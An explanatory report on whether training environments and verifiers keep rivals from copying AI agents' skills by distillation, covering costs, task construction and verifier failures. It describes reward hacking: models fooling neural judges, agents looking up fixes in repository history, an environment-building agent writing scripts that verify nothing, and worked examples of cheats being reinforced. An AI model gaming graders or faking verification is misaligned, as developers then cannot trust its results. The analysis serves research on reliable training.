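# Training environments and verifiers as a barrier to copying the skills of AI agents

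## Why copying a reasoning model was cheap, and what agents change

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer who cannot look inside a rival's model can still ask it questions, save the answers and train on them. In early 2025 several small research groups found that about a thousand worked solutions could transfer much of a mathematical reasoning skill that had taken an original developer well over a hundred thousand hours of chip time to train. AI companies have since turned to agents, models that work through long tasks with software. Whether the same shortcut exists for agents is disputed. An agent is trained in a simulated work environment with an automatic grader, and its outputs include neither.

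### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. It writes by picking one token after another. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are usually billions of numbers. Developers first set these by pretraining, in which an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anybody can download these "open-weight" models and train them further.

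Supervised fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. The developer supplies a prompt $x$ and a wanted response $y$, and the algorithm minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is to say that it raises the probability of each token of the given response, one after another. The method needs finished examples and nothing else. In the commonest form of distillation the teacher writes those examples. (In a variant, on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempts and the teacher scores or corrects them.)

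Reinforcement learning starts from a score instead of an example. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model of that name. For each question the model writes 16 complete attempts, or rollouts. A verifier, meaning an automatic check, gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then compares each attempt with its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

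and makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less so. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and four attempts out of sixteen are right. The right ones then get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all sixteen fail, or all succeed, the scores do not differ and the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek's verifier for mathematics was a simple rule that compared the final answer with the known one. For programming contests, the verifier ran the code on test cases. The team avoided using another neural network as judge because it had seen models score well with such a judge without solving the problem, a failure known as reward hacking.

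### The copies of early 2025

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made long written reasoning before an answer a selling point. OpenAI attributed the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish its training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a training method and a model of comparable strength. The model's first version, trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-question contest for strong secondary-school students.

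For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions and collected reasoning and answers to them from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. They dropped every question that either of two smaller models could already solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 examples across 50 subject areas, favouring longer reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on those examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 GPU-hours.

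The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when, at the time of use, the program replaced each attempt by the model to stop thinking with the word "Wait". Gemini itself scored 60.0%, o1 74.4% and DeepSeek-R1 79.8%. The test has thirty questions, each worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little, but a jump from eight right answers to fifteen is unlikely to be luck. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result with a thousand. A thousand examples picked at random gave only 36.7%, so much of the gain came from how the examples were chosen.

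The s1 model did less well on a newer exam, AIME 2025, scoring 26.7% without the "Wait" trick, against 70.0% for DeepSeek-R1. A week after the release, the team kept the same thousand questions, replaced Gemini's solutions with DeepSeek-R1's, and got 50.0% on the 2025 exam. The quality of the teacher therefore mattered a good deal, but even the better copy scored well below DeepSeek-R1.

Other groups got similar results. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) used 817 examples and reported a rise from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao et al., 2025) used 17,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 and reported a rise from 16.7% to 56.7%. All three groups started from the same Qwen model, but their baseline scores for it differ by up to ten points, which shows how rough these measurements are. Their final scores are much closer together.

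The field has since moved on from that exam and shifted its focus away from mathematics. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that demand for new training material now centres on coding and office work, and one interviewee thought the share of mathematics was shrinking.

### Why so little data was enough

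A teacher model solves a mathematics problem entirely in text, so a student model can learn the skill by training on the teacher's worked solutions. The student may also have much of the ability already. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that pretraining had exposed their model to large amounts of reasoning, and that a thousand examples merely activated an ability it already had. An experiment by Ye and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained two Qwen models of the same size on the same 817 examples. The older model, which had poorer mathematical pretraining, scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, while the newer one scored 57.1%.

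The kind of training text matters as much as the student model. When Ye and colleagues trained the newer model on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from a public collection, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. Ordinary solutions show the steps that worked but leave out the false starts and the checking, which seem to be what the student lacks.

Li and colleagues tested this by damaging the training examples in controlled ways and measuring the average score on four mathematics benchmarks. The untrained student scored 56.7%, and a student trained on about 4,600 intact, correct examples scored 66.3%. Training only on examples that ended in a wrong answer still gave 63.1%. Shuffling all the reasoning steps gave 56.1%, no better than no training. Deleting the reasoning and leaving only the final solution gave 49.5%, which is worse than no training. They conclude that the student learns from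 the structure of the reasoning and that its content hardly matters. That slightly overstates the result, since replacing every digit with a random one lowered the score to 2.7%, but training did tolerate errors. In the s1 dataset, too, only 53.6% of the solutions were correct.

This makes copying much easier. DeepSeek could not have trained its model without a reliable verifier, but the student models of early 2025 could learn from solutions nobody had checked.

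### The discovery-copying cost gap

Guo and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $294,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Most of that went to the first version, which was trained only by reinforcement learning. It ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million attempts in total (calculated from the published settings), and learned only from the score at the end of each attempt. A copier uses the results of that search, and seven GPU-hours at the same price would cost $14.

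The discovery-copying cost gap is the difference between the cost of developing a capability first and the cost of reproducing it from a released model. The figures above illustrate this gap but do not measure it, because the comparison is uneven in several ways.

- DeepSeek's figure omits the pretraining of the base model and the trial runs on a smaller model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a reconstruction of how research projects unfolded, also lists two approaches that DeepSeek tried early on and abandoned. A copier pays for none of these dead ends.
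- The $14 omits the purchase of 59,000 answers from Gemini, the grading and filtering, and the researchers' time. It also omits the pretraining of Qwen, which the copier got for nothing.
- The copy is worse than the original. Measured from the student's starting point, the version of s1 that learned from DeepSeek-R1 covered a little over half of the distance to its teacher on AIME 2024. What the remaining distance would have cost is unknown.

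Even after a generous correction for all this, the copier spends a small fraction of what the discoverer spent. The wider this gap, the less time a developer has to earn back the cost of discovery.

### What an agent adds

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a terminal, browser or file system, over many steps, receiving the result of each step before taking the next. The harness is the program that connects the model to its tools and returns the results. A typical training task for a coding agent, as Barber and Denain describe it, consists of a software project frozen while some of its tests fail, an instruction to repair it, and a grader that runs the tests afterwards. The agent opens and edits files, runs the code, reads the error message and tries again.

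The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version. The environment, which is the simulated workplace, has a state $s_t$ that the agent cannot see in full. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of everything it has seen and done. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The verifier acts as the reward function, which turns what happened into a number, and it often does this only once, at the end. A trajectory is the ordered record of reasoning, actions and observations. The horizon is the length of the task, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need.

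In a mathematics problem, the transition function $P$ is trivial because only the page changes and the model writes the page itself, so a saved solution contains the whole episode. An agent's trajectory also contains responses from an environment that the agent did not write. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an online overview, points out that a fixed dataset captures one trajectory and not the consequences of the other actions the agent might have taken. If a student model opens the wrong file at step twelve, it is in a situation that the recording may not cover.

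DeepSeek's report on R1 gives an early sign that agents would be harder to copy. R1 could not use tools. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the checks took so long to run that they slowed training, and the company concedes that R1 was not much better at such tasks than the model it was trained from.

### The claim that environments are a barrier

Some people in the industry conclude from this difference that training environments can be a "moat", investors' term for an advantage that competitors cannot easily overcome. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* presents a talk by Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which sells training data and environments. Foody has an obvious interest in the idea, though that does not make it wrong. As an argument about copying, it needs three premises to hold together,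 because a copier who gets round any one of them faces no barrier.

The first premise is that the environments and verifiers used to train a model do not show in its outputs. A user who asks an agent to repair a program sees the repair and perhaps the steps, but not the thousands of practice projects the agent trained on or the tests that scored its work. The premise would be false if a copier could work back from what an agent does to tasks and checks good enough to train on. It would also be false if the copier could run the agent in the copier's own environment and record everything.

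The second premise is that environments and verifiers are expensive to build. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the cost of a single task between $200 and $2,000, and a developer needs a great many tasks. Guo and colleagues were more optimistic in 2025, writing of tool use that "it is not hard to build an RL environment" and expecting the next version of their model to fix its weakness in that area. The premise would be wrong if models could generate sound environments with little human help, or if free environments trained agents as well as proprietary ones. The relevant cost is what a latecomer would pay, which may be much less than the pioneer paid.

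The third premise, that a copier cannot do without environments and verifiers, matters most, and the usual argument for it is weaker than it looks. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, a conversation with two people from the environment platform Prime Intellect, claims that reinforcement learning can go beyond fine-tuning or distillation on tasks for which no model examples exist. That describes the discoverer's position well, but a copier by definition has examples, since the teacher produces them on request. The better argument for the premise is the one about the wrong file on step twelve, that recordings do not show a student how to recover from problems the teacher never ran into.

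The premise would fail if a student trained only on recorded trajectories, without ever running a verifier, came close to its teacher on tasks that neither had practised, including long ones. Some developers already act as if imitation is valuable. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier lean towards supervised fine-tuning, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up and examples are easy to add to the mix. This shows what is convenient for a trailing lab, but it is little evidence of how much skill the lab's models gain. The premise could also partly fail if imitation delivered most of the skill and a short period of practice in a few cheap environments supplied the rest, in which case the barrier would exist but be low.

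## How a training environment is built and what it costs

How well environments protect a developer depends partly on how much work they take to build, which varies a good deal between kinds of software. According to Barber and Denain, builders often prepare a separate environment for each coding task, whereas a single replica of a spreadsheet program can serve hundreds of tasks.

### From a pull request to a coding task

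Programmers keep a project in a repository, which stores every version of its files as a chain of commits. On GitHub, the largest host of repositories, people propose edits to a project by submitting a pull request, often in response to an issue, which is a written report of a fault. Once the project's maintainers accept the edits, the record contains nearly everything a training task needs: the faulty version, the issue, the repair and usually some new tests that catch the fault.

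A builder can turn a past pull request into a training task, for example one that fixed a calendar library's rejection of 29 February as a date. The builder first checks that the pull request is suitable. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the method behind SWE-rebench, a collection of such tasks extracted automatically from GitHub. The process accepts a pull request only if the maintainers merged it into the main version, the problem is adequately described, and the edits touch more than one file. The edits must also add or change tests, because those tests will be used to grade solutions.

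The builder then splits the pull request into parts. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, did this for a coding-agent model. The team divides each pull request into a buggy state, a fix and a set of test changes. For the calendar library, the buggy state is the commit just before the repair. The agent will start from that commit, without access to the fix or the new tests.

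Getting the old code to run is often the laborious part. The library needs particular versions of Python and of every package it relies on, and code that worked three years ago may fail with today's versions. Builders therefore install everything in a container, a sealed bundle of files and programs that behaves the same on any machine. Docker is the most common format. In SWE-rebench, a language model reads the project's documentation and setup files and writes a recipe that lists the Python version, the installation commands and the command that runs the tests. The Qwen Team gives the whole job to an agent, which builds the container and writes a script to check solutions. This agent sometimes took shortcuts and wrote scripts that did not really verify anything. The team now filters out such scripts automatically and has trained a special model to build environments better.

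The instruction usually comes from the issue. In the example, it might be a short complaint that the library raises an error for 29 February 2024. It must make clear to a competent stranger what behaviour the tests require, without giving away the repair. If a hidden test also requires a specific error message for 30 February that is not in the issue, a good repair will fail. The Qwen Team runs a quality-assurance agent over its tasks to remove ambiguous instructions and mismatched tests.

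To select the tests, the builder runs them on the buggy version and again on the repaired one. Let $F$ be the tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, and $P$ the tests that pass both times. In the example, $F$ contains the new test for 29 February and $P$ contains all the old tests for ordinary dates. The reward for an attempt is then

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test in } F \cup P \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

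The tests in $F$ check that the agent repaired the fault, and those in $P$ check that it broke nothing else. SWE-rebench keeps a task only if $F$ contains at least one test, the fix makes every initially failing test pass, and every test that passed before the fix still passes after it.

A full copy of the calendar library's repository also contains later commits, including the repair. An agent that looked up the repair would earn the reward without solving the problem, which is a simple case of reward hacking. As a standard precaution, the Qwen Team deletes the repository's branches and tags, which are labels that lead to other commits, and its remotes, which are links to the online copy.

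Finally, the builder starts a fresh container and checks that the tests fail on the untouched code and pass once the reference fix is in place. The Qwen Team requires its scripts to distinguish the two states reliably, which excludes tests that pass or fail by chance. If these checks succeed, the builder saves the container as an image, a template from which a machine can start any number of identical copies.

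Most pull requests do not become usable tasks. SWE-rebench began with 450,000 of them from 30,000 repositories and ended with 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty. Software does the filtering, so it takes mainly machine time, and a latecomer can go through the same public archive. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, so a collection of this size is large enough to be useful to a serious developer. The Qwen Team generated about 800,000 more tasks by introducing bugs into working code.

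Private code is harder to get. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquire defunct startups for their repositories, and *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes data vendors spending heavily on companies' repositories. The vendors want the same pairs of bugs and fixes that GitHub provides for free, but in code that rivals have not seen.

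### A replica of an office application

Office work leaves no comparable record. Nobody publishes a company's accounts from before and after an analyst built a pivot table, together with a test of whether the table is right. The builder of a training environment therefore has to create a simulated workplace and then come up with the tasks.

To build a training environment for spreadsheet work, developers write a program that behaves enough like Excel, fill it with plausible data and find a way to return it to its starting state after each attempt. The agent also needs a way to operate the program. According to Kourabi and Patel, the tooling company HUD provides this by putting the program in a container and adding a server on top, which offers the agent actions such as clicking at a given position or typing text. The server turns each action into an operation on the program and returns what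 the agent would see. It also records every action and response. Developers use these records to find bugs, and later as training material.

Once the replica is built, each new task is comparatively cheap. One of Barber and Denain's examples asks for a pivot table that shows revenue by region, and the grader compares the agent's table with a reference solution. Other tasks can use the same program with different data and a different instruction. Engineers build the replica, but professionals from the relevant field usually design the tasks, write the expected answers and specify the reward. Where no single answer is right, they write a rubric, a list of criteria for a model or a person to judge by. ChinaTalk gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint, for which a vendor might hire management consultants and designers to define a good slide deck.

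An environment can also combine several replicas. Kourabi and Patel describe one that links a copy of the messaging app Slack to a browser and a code editor, so that a simulated colleague can message the agent partway through a programming task and ask for something different. A GitHub pull request contains no such interruption. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments are moving towards the full set of tools that a working engineer has open.

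A bad replica may be worth nothing, because an agent trained on it can learn to work around faults that the real site does not have. A researcher at an AI lab complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does" is have a language model write a buggy website, and that the market has a great many useless environments as a result. The makers of the original software have an easier time. Google, for example, already owns working versions of its spreadsheet, slide and mail programs.

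### Matching the difficulty to the model

Even a correct task can teach a model nothing if it is too hard or too easy. The kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek uses gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, so Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that the model sometimes solves. Several gave a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

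Simple probability shows why the floor lies about there. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, and each attempt is independent, then the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With 64 attempts, the chance of a mixed group (at least one success and one failure) is about 73% for a task the model solves 2% of the time, and 86% at 3%. At 0.5% it is 27%, so nearly three-quarters of the time the developer would pay for 64 long attempts from which the model learns nothing. The number of attempts matters as much as the difficulty. With 16 attempts per task, as in DeepSeek's account of R1, the chance for a 2% task is 28%.

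Low pass rates also make each success count for more in training. Under DeepSeek's formula, one success among 64 attempts gets a weight of $\sqrt{63}$, or about +7.9, while each failure gets about −0.13. The large weight is useful if the solution is correct, but if the test passed a wrong solution, training reinforces the mistake just as strongly, so hard tasks need particularly careful graders.

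A pass rate of zero may mean that a task is very hard or that it is impossible. In the calendar example, the missing error message would produce a pass rate of zero however good the model was. One founder's remedy is to have a second person solve the task without seeing the reference answer. The Qwen Team estimates a pass rate for each training task and removes tasks that are too easy, along with what it calls noisy failures.

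At the other end, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested that a developer might discard a task once the model succeeds on about 70% of attempts. Such a task still gives plenty of contrast between rewards, because their spread within a group depends on $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at a pass rate of 70%, compared with a maximum of 0.25 at 50%. The developer would more likely discard it because the model has little left to learn from it and the same computing time could go to a harder task.

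A good collection of tasks therefore spans a range of difficulty. The same interviewee described a mix in which the model at first solves some tasks 30% of the time, some 5% of the time and some never. As it improves on the easier tasks, it starts to solve some that it could not solve before. A researcher at another lab added that the tasks should draw on shared skills, which is presumably why progress on one helps with the next.

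Each of these percentages depends on both the task and the model. A much weaker model may score zero on all the tasks that suit the strongest one, so a latecomer who obtained a leader's newest environments might get no signal from them. Conversely, tasks that the leader dropped because its model solved them 70% of the time may be about right for a model a year behind. Each developer therefore has to repeat the calibration, which takes computing time but little invention, since the developer only has to run its own model on the tasks and count the successes.

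### What builders charge

Kourabi and Patel put the price of a simple website replica at about $20,000, and they report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent. The buyer pays for a replica once and can reuse it to train later models. Faithful copies of complicated products cost far more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures of around $300,000 for something like Slack.

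Founders of environment companies and a researcher at a smaller lab put the usual price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. Particularly complex software-engineering tasks can reach $20,000, but this is rare. Vendors often sell tasks and environments together, so it is not always clear whether these prices include a share of the environment. If they do not, the full cost per task depends heavily on how many tasks the environment supports. A $300,000 replica adds $1,000 to the cost of each task if it supports 300 tasks, and $10,000 if it supports 30.

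A buyer with money may still have trouble getting what it needs. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main bottleneck was controlling quality as production grows. One founder said that finding experts is not very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher wondered how an employer can tell whether contractors are doing the work themselves or having a language model do it. Graders rarely work the first time, so builders have to revise them repeatedly as models defeat them. For one founder, the limit on the company's revenue is the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard.

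These prices are therefore what a task costs from a vendor that already has a process for checking it. A developer starting from nothing would also have to pay for the bad tasks. All of these figures come from a small number of people in a secretive market, most of whom have something to sell.

Total spending on environments is harder to determine. In September 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, but this does not establish what the company then spent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion, by the outlet's estimate, went to training, research and internal use. At that pace, $1 billion a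 year would equal about a twelfth of the spending on those three uses. Anthropic's total computing bill has since grown. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a short analysis by Josh You for Epoch AI, puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone.

ChinaTalk estimates that American vendors are selling roughly half a billion dollars of data to Chinese labs. Environments are only part of this, so the figure is an upper limit on environment sales. It still indicates that companies behind the frontier can buy data on a considerable scale. One vendor, AfterQuery, reportedly has annual revenue of $100 million, half of it from Chinese customers.

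### What the attempts cost

A developer pays for a task again each time a model practises on it. The best-known estimate is in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay published by their company, Mechanize. Mechanize sells environments, and the essay concludes that labs should spend more on each one, so its assumptions should be checked carefully.

The essay starts from the length of a transcript. An attempt at a task in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of repairs to real software projects, took about 20,000 tokens. In August 2025 Erdil and colleagues were already seeing about 100,000 in the newest training tasks, and because lengths had been growing about fivefold a year, they projected 500,000 a year later. They priced these at $15 per million tokens, which was what xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model. With 64 attempts per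 task, the cost of one training run is

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480 \text{ per task.}$$

They assume that a lab uses each task five times across experiments and final training runs, which brings the computing cost to $2,400 per task. They argue that it would make little sense to economise on a $100 task and then spend $2,400 training a model on it. Data and computing power complement each other, so a poor task wastes most of the money spent on both.

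At the usual prices, a collection of 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million to build, and running it would cost an estimated $24 million. The running cost is less reliable than the building cost. Erdil and colleagues take their figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek's training of R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 per question for that run. The $15 is a retail price, which can be far above the cost of the chips. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. A transcript also includes file contents and test results that the agent reads but does not write, and AI companies usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes.

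The table varies one assumption at a time. The last row applies Anthropic's overall margin to another company's price, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

| Assumption | Cost per task, one run | 10,000 tasks, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| As Erdil and colleagues have it | $480 | $24 million |
| 16 attempts instead of 64 | $120 | $6 million |
| 100,000 tokens instead of 500,000 | $96 | $4.8 million |
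| Computing at 15% of the retail price | $72 | $3.6 million |

Erdil and colleagues answer the objection about retail prices by counting the $15 as an opportunity cost, because a company that uses its chips for training cannot sell that computing time to customers. This reasoning holds as long as customers are waiting, and Anthropic says in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded its capacity. It applies less well to a copier with few customers, whose cost is closer to the rental price of the chips.

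The essay also predicted that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, but the people Barber and Denain interviewed some time after it appeared still mostly gave prices below $2,000. Even with the corrections, building 10,000 tasks costs roughly as much as running them, with each bill somewhere between a few million and a few tens of millions of dollars.

That is much more than the $294,000 that DeepSeek estimated for R1, and more still than the cheap copies cost. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars could afford 10,000 tasks at commercial prices, but a university group could not. The company could also cut the building cost to a fraction by extracting its coding tasks from GitHub, as DeepSeek did.

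### Running thousands of attempts at once

Practice on this scale is also an engineering problem, because every attempt at an agent's task needs its own container to keep one agent's edits out of another's files. Kourabi and Patel infer from accounts of Kimi, a Chinese developer's family of models, that a lab's system can run more than 10,000 containers simultaneously. Running 64 attempts at each of 156 tasks at once would already take 9,984.

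The Qwen Team's system, MegaFlow, runs on Alibaba's cloud and uses Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts, places and removes containers across many machines. Each task passes through a fixed series of stages. During the rollout, the agent program's container and the environment's container usually run together in a unit that Kubernetes calls a pod. This keeps the delay on each command small, which matters because an agent may send a hundred commands during a task. Other services the task needs, such as a database, can run in the same pod. When the agent has finished, a separate container runs the verification, and a last stage interprets the results and extracts the measurements.

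Resetting a coding environment is easy in principle, since the system can delete the container and start another from the saved image, which restores the calendar library with its fault intact. Resetting a replica of an office application takes more care, because its state includes messages, records and user accounts, and any change left over from one attempt would affect the next.

Scheduling is a greater difficulty. Attempts at the same task take very different amounts of time, and a simple system leaves chips idle while it waits for the slowest to finish before comparing them and updating the model. The problem grows as agents improve. The average attempt by the Qwen Team's software-engineering model grew from 50 to 130 turns during reinforcement learning. The team lowers the reward for attempts that exceed a maximum number of turns, which discourages the agent from continuing indefinitely.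 ChinaTalk cites a study in which running these attempts, known as rollouts, took up more than 70% of the time spent on reinforcement learning.

Updating the model while some attempts are still running can save time. Kourabi and Patel describe this technique, known as in-flight weight updates. The system replaces the model's parameters with newer ones, and the unfinished attempts continue from where they were. They say this can double the number of training steps in the same time. The drawback is that an older version of the model begins an attempt and a newer one finishes it, with some of the stored intermediate results still dating from the older version.

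DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the checks were slow. Systems of this kind address much of that problem, and a latecomer no longer has to design one from scratch. *Orchard* (2026), which presents an open-source framework for training agents, compares the systems available as of April 2026. It distinguishes large ones such as MegaFlow, which manage environments as part of a wider training system, from small services that do little more than start and stop containers and run commands in them. A small service works with any harness and any training program. It can support reinforcement learning, the testing of finished models and distillation equally well, so a developer that only wants to record a stronger agent at work can use one without setting up reinforcement learning.

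## What verifiers check and how they fail

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior the verifier rewards, so a model can learn the wrong behavior if the verifier is faulty. The calendar task uses unit tests, the usual verifier for code. Other kinds of work need other checks, and each covers only part of what a human supervisor would want to know.

### Kinds of verifier

A unit test runs the agent's program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it checks the program only for that input. If the calendar library's tests cover only 29 February 2024, a repair that works for 2024 but fails for 2028 earns the full reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who use tests as their standard of truth, note in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that a finite set of tests cannot establish that a program works on every input. Tests also don't measure the quality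 of a passing solution. A researcher at a smaller lab told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass, some with much better engineering trade-offs, and all get the same score.

When an agent works inside an application, the verifier can compare the final state of a database or file with the expected state. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026), head of applied research at Prime Intellect, counts this among the easy cases because the builder often knows exactly what the database should contain at the end. If the task is to move a customer's booking to Friday, a few lines of code can look up the booking and check its date. An advantage of this method is that the agent may click through menus in any order. But the check misses anything the records don't show, such as a rude message or a fee the agent never mentioned to the customer. It also misses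 damage elsewhere in the database unless the builder compares the other records too. And it works badly when several end states are acceptable. For example, a sensible pivot table with its columns in a different order fails a strict comparison with the reference table.

Some tasks end in a single answer, which the verifier compares with a key. Barber and Denain's examples include finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a replica of Airbnb and calculating companies' five-year growth rates in a replica of a Bloomberg terminal. An exact-answer check is easy to run, but it cannot distinguish sound work from a lucky guess. It can also be hard to tell whether two answers are equal. Plesner and colleagues give the example of a checker that compares strings of characters and so rejects $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$ because the key has $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$, which is the same number.

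Reports, slide decks and the handling of a refund request have no answer key, so a language model usually reads the work and scores it against a rubric. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, describe how OpenAI recruited more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for answers to medical questions. A model with a rubric can assess tone, completeness and argument, which no unit test can. It can also be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Plesner and colleagues cite work showing that such judges are sensitive to reading order and to how their instructions are phrased. A judge that sees only the finished report may be unable to check its figures, so builders of office tasks often combine a model's judgement with programmed checks. Some developers of coding agents use looser checks, known as soft verification, that never run the tests.

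### What each error teaches the model

A verifier can accept a wrong solution (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that model judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones, especially in mathematics.

Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at a hard task. Two attempts solve it. Two others exploit a gap in the tests and get full marks without solving it, and the remaining 96 fail. The average reward is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.196, so under DeepSeek's formula each rewarded attempt gets a weight of

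$$\frac{1-0.04}{0.196} \approx +4.9,$$

and each failure gets about −0.2. The algorithm has no other information about the attempts. It therefore makes cheating more probable to exactly the same degree as solving the task, and half of the rewarded attempts teach the model to cheat. Judged by its average accuracy this is a very good verifier, which gave the right verdict on 98 attempts out of 100.

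If a share $s$ of attempts succeed honestly and a share $c$ cheat undetected, cheating accounts for $c/(s+c)$ of the rewarded attempts. When $c$ is 2%, that is one in sixteen on a task that the model solves honestly 30% of the time, and four in five on a task that it solves honestly 0.5% of the time. Developers look for tasks with pass rates of a few per cent, where a small gap in the verifier can mean that much of the rewarded behaviour is cheating. They cannot detect this from the pass rate alone, because the harder task would have a pass rate of 2.5%, which is within the range they look for.

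Rejecting correct solutions does a different kind of harm. Suppose no attempt cheats, but the tests reject one of the two correct solutions because it gives a function an unexpected name. The accepted solution gets a weight of about +10, and the rejected one gets −0.1, like any failure. The model still learns, but from half as many correct examples, and it learns to prefer whatever name the tests expect. If the tests reject both solutions, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing.

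The two errors do the most harm when they occur together. If the tests reject both honest solutions and accept both cheats, the 2% pass rate makes the task look properly calibrated, but every rewarded attempt teaches the agent to cheat.

### Why the pattern of errors matters more than the rate

Some theory suggests that none of this should matter much. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model the training of a language model with an unreliable verifier and find that the outcome depends on a single quantity,

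$$J = \Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - \Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

As long as $J$ is positive, wrong solutions gradually disappear, and the verifier's errors only slow this down. If $J$ is negative, the model gets worse. In the example above, $J$ is 0.98, so training should go almost perfectly.

The theory assumes that the verifier's errors are random, while the example assumes a cheat that passes every time. If the verifier passed two of the 98 wrong attempts at random, a wrong attempt would gain 4.9 when it passed and lose 0.2 otherwise. That averages about −0.1, so the model would still move away from wrong solutions. A cheat that works every time gains 4.9 every time, however rarely the verifier accepts wrong attempts in general. Rad and colleagues also find that when several kinds of right solution compete, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds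 out the others. The algorithm rewards a reliable cheat just as it rewards a right solution, which implies that a cheat that starts out more common than honest solutions would displace them.

Plesner and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on short Python problems and, with probability $p$, inverted all the test results for a group of attempts. Inverting a group's rewards reverses the sign of each attempt's weight in the training update, so the expected signal shrinks to $(1-2p)$ of its normal size, or 60% at $p = 0.2$. Clean training raised the model's score from 0.49 to 0.89, and with up to 20% of groups inverted, the score stayed within one percentage point of 0.89. The model tolerated these errors well, although the evaluation used only 90 problems and the confidence interval at 20% allows for a loss of nearly three points.

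They then replaced the tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. In single runs, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for random errors and for a good judge, but much less well for a poor one. The team works at Handshake AI, which sells training data and environments to AI labs and would benefit if customers accepted imperfect verifiers.

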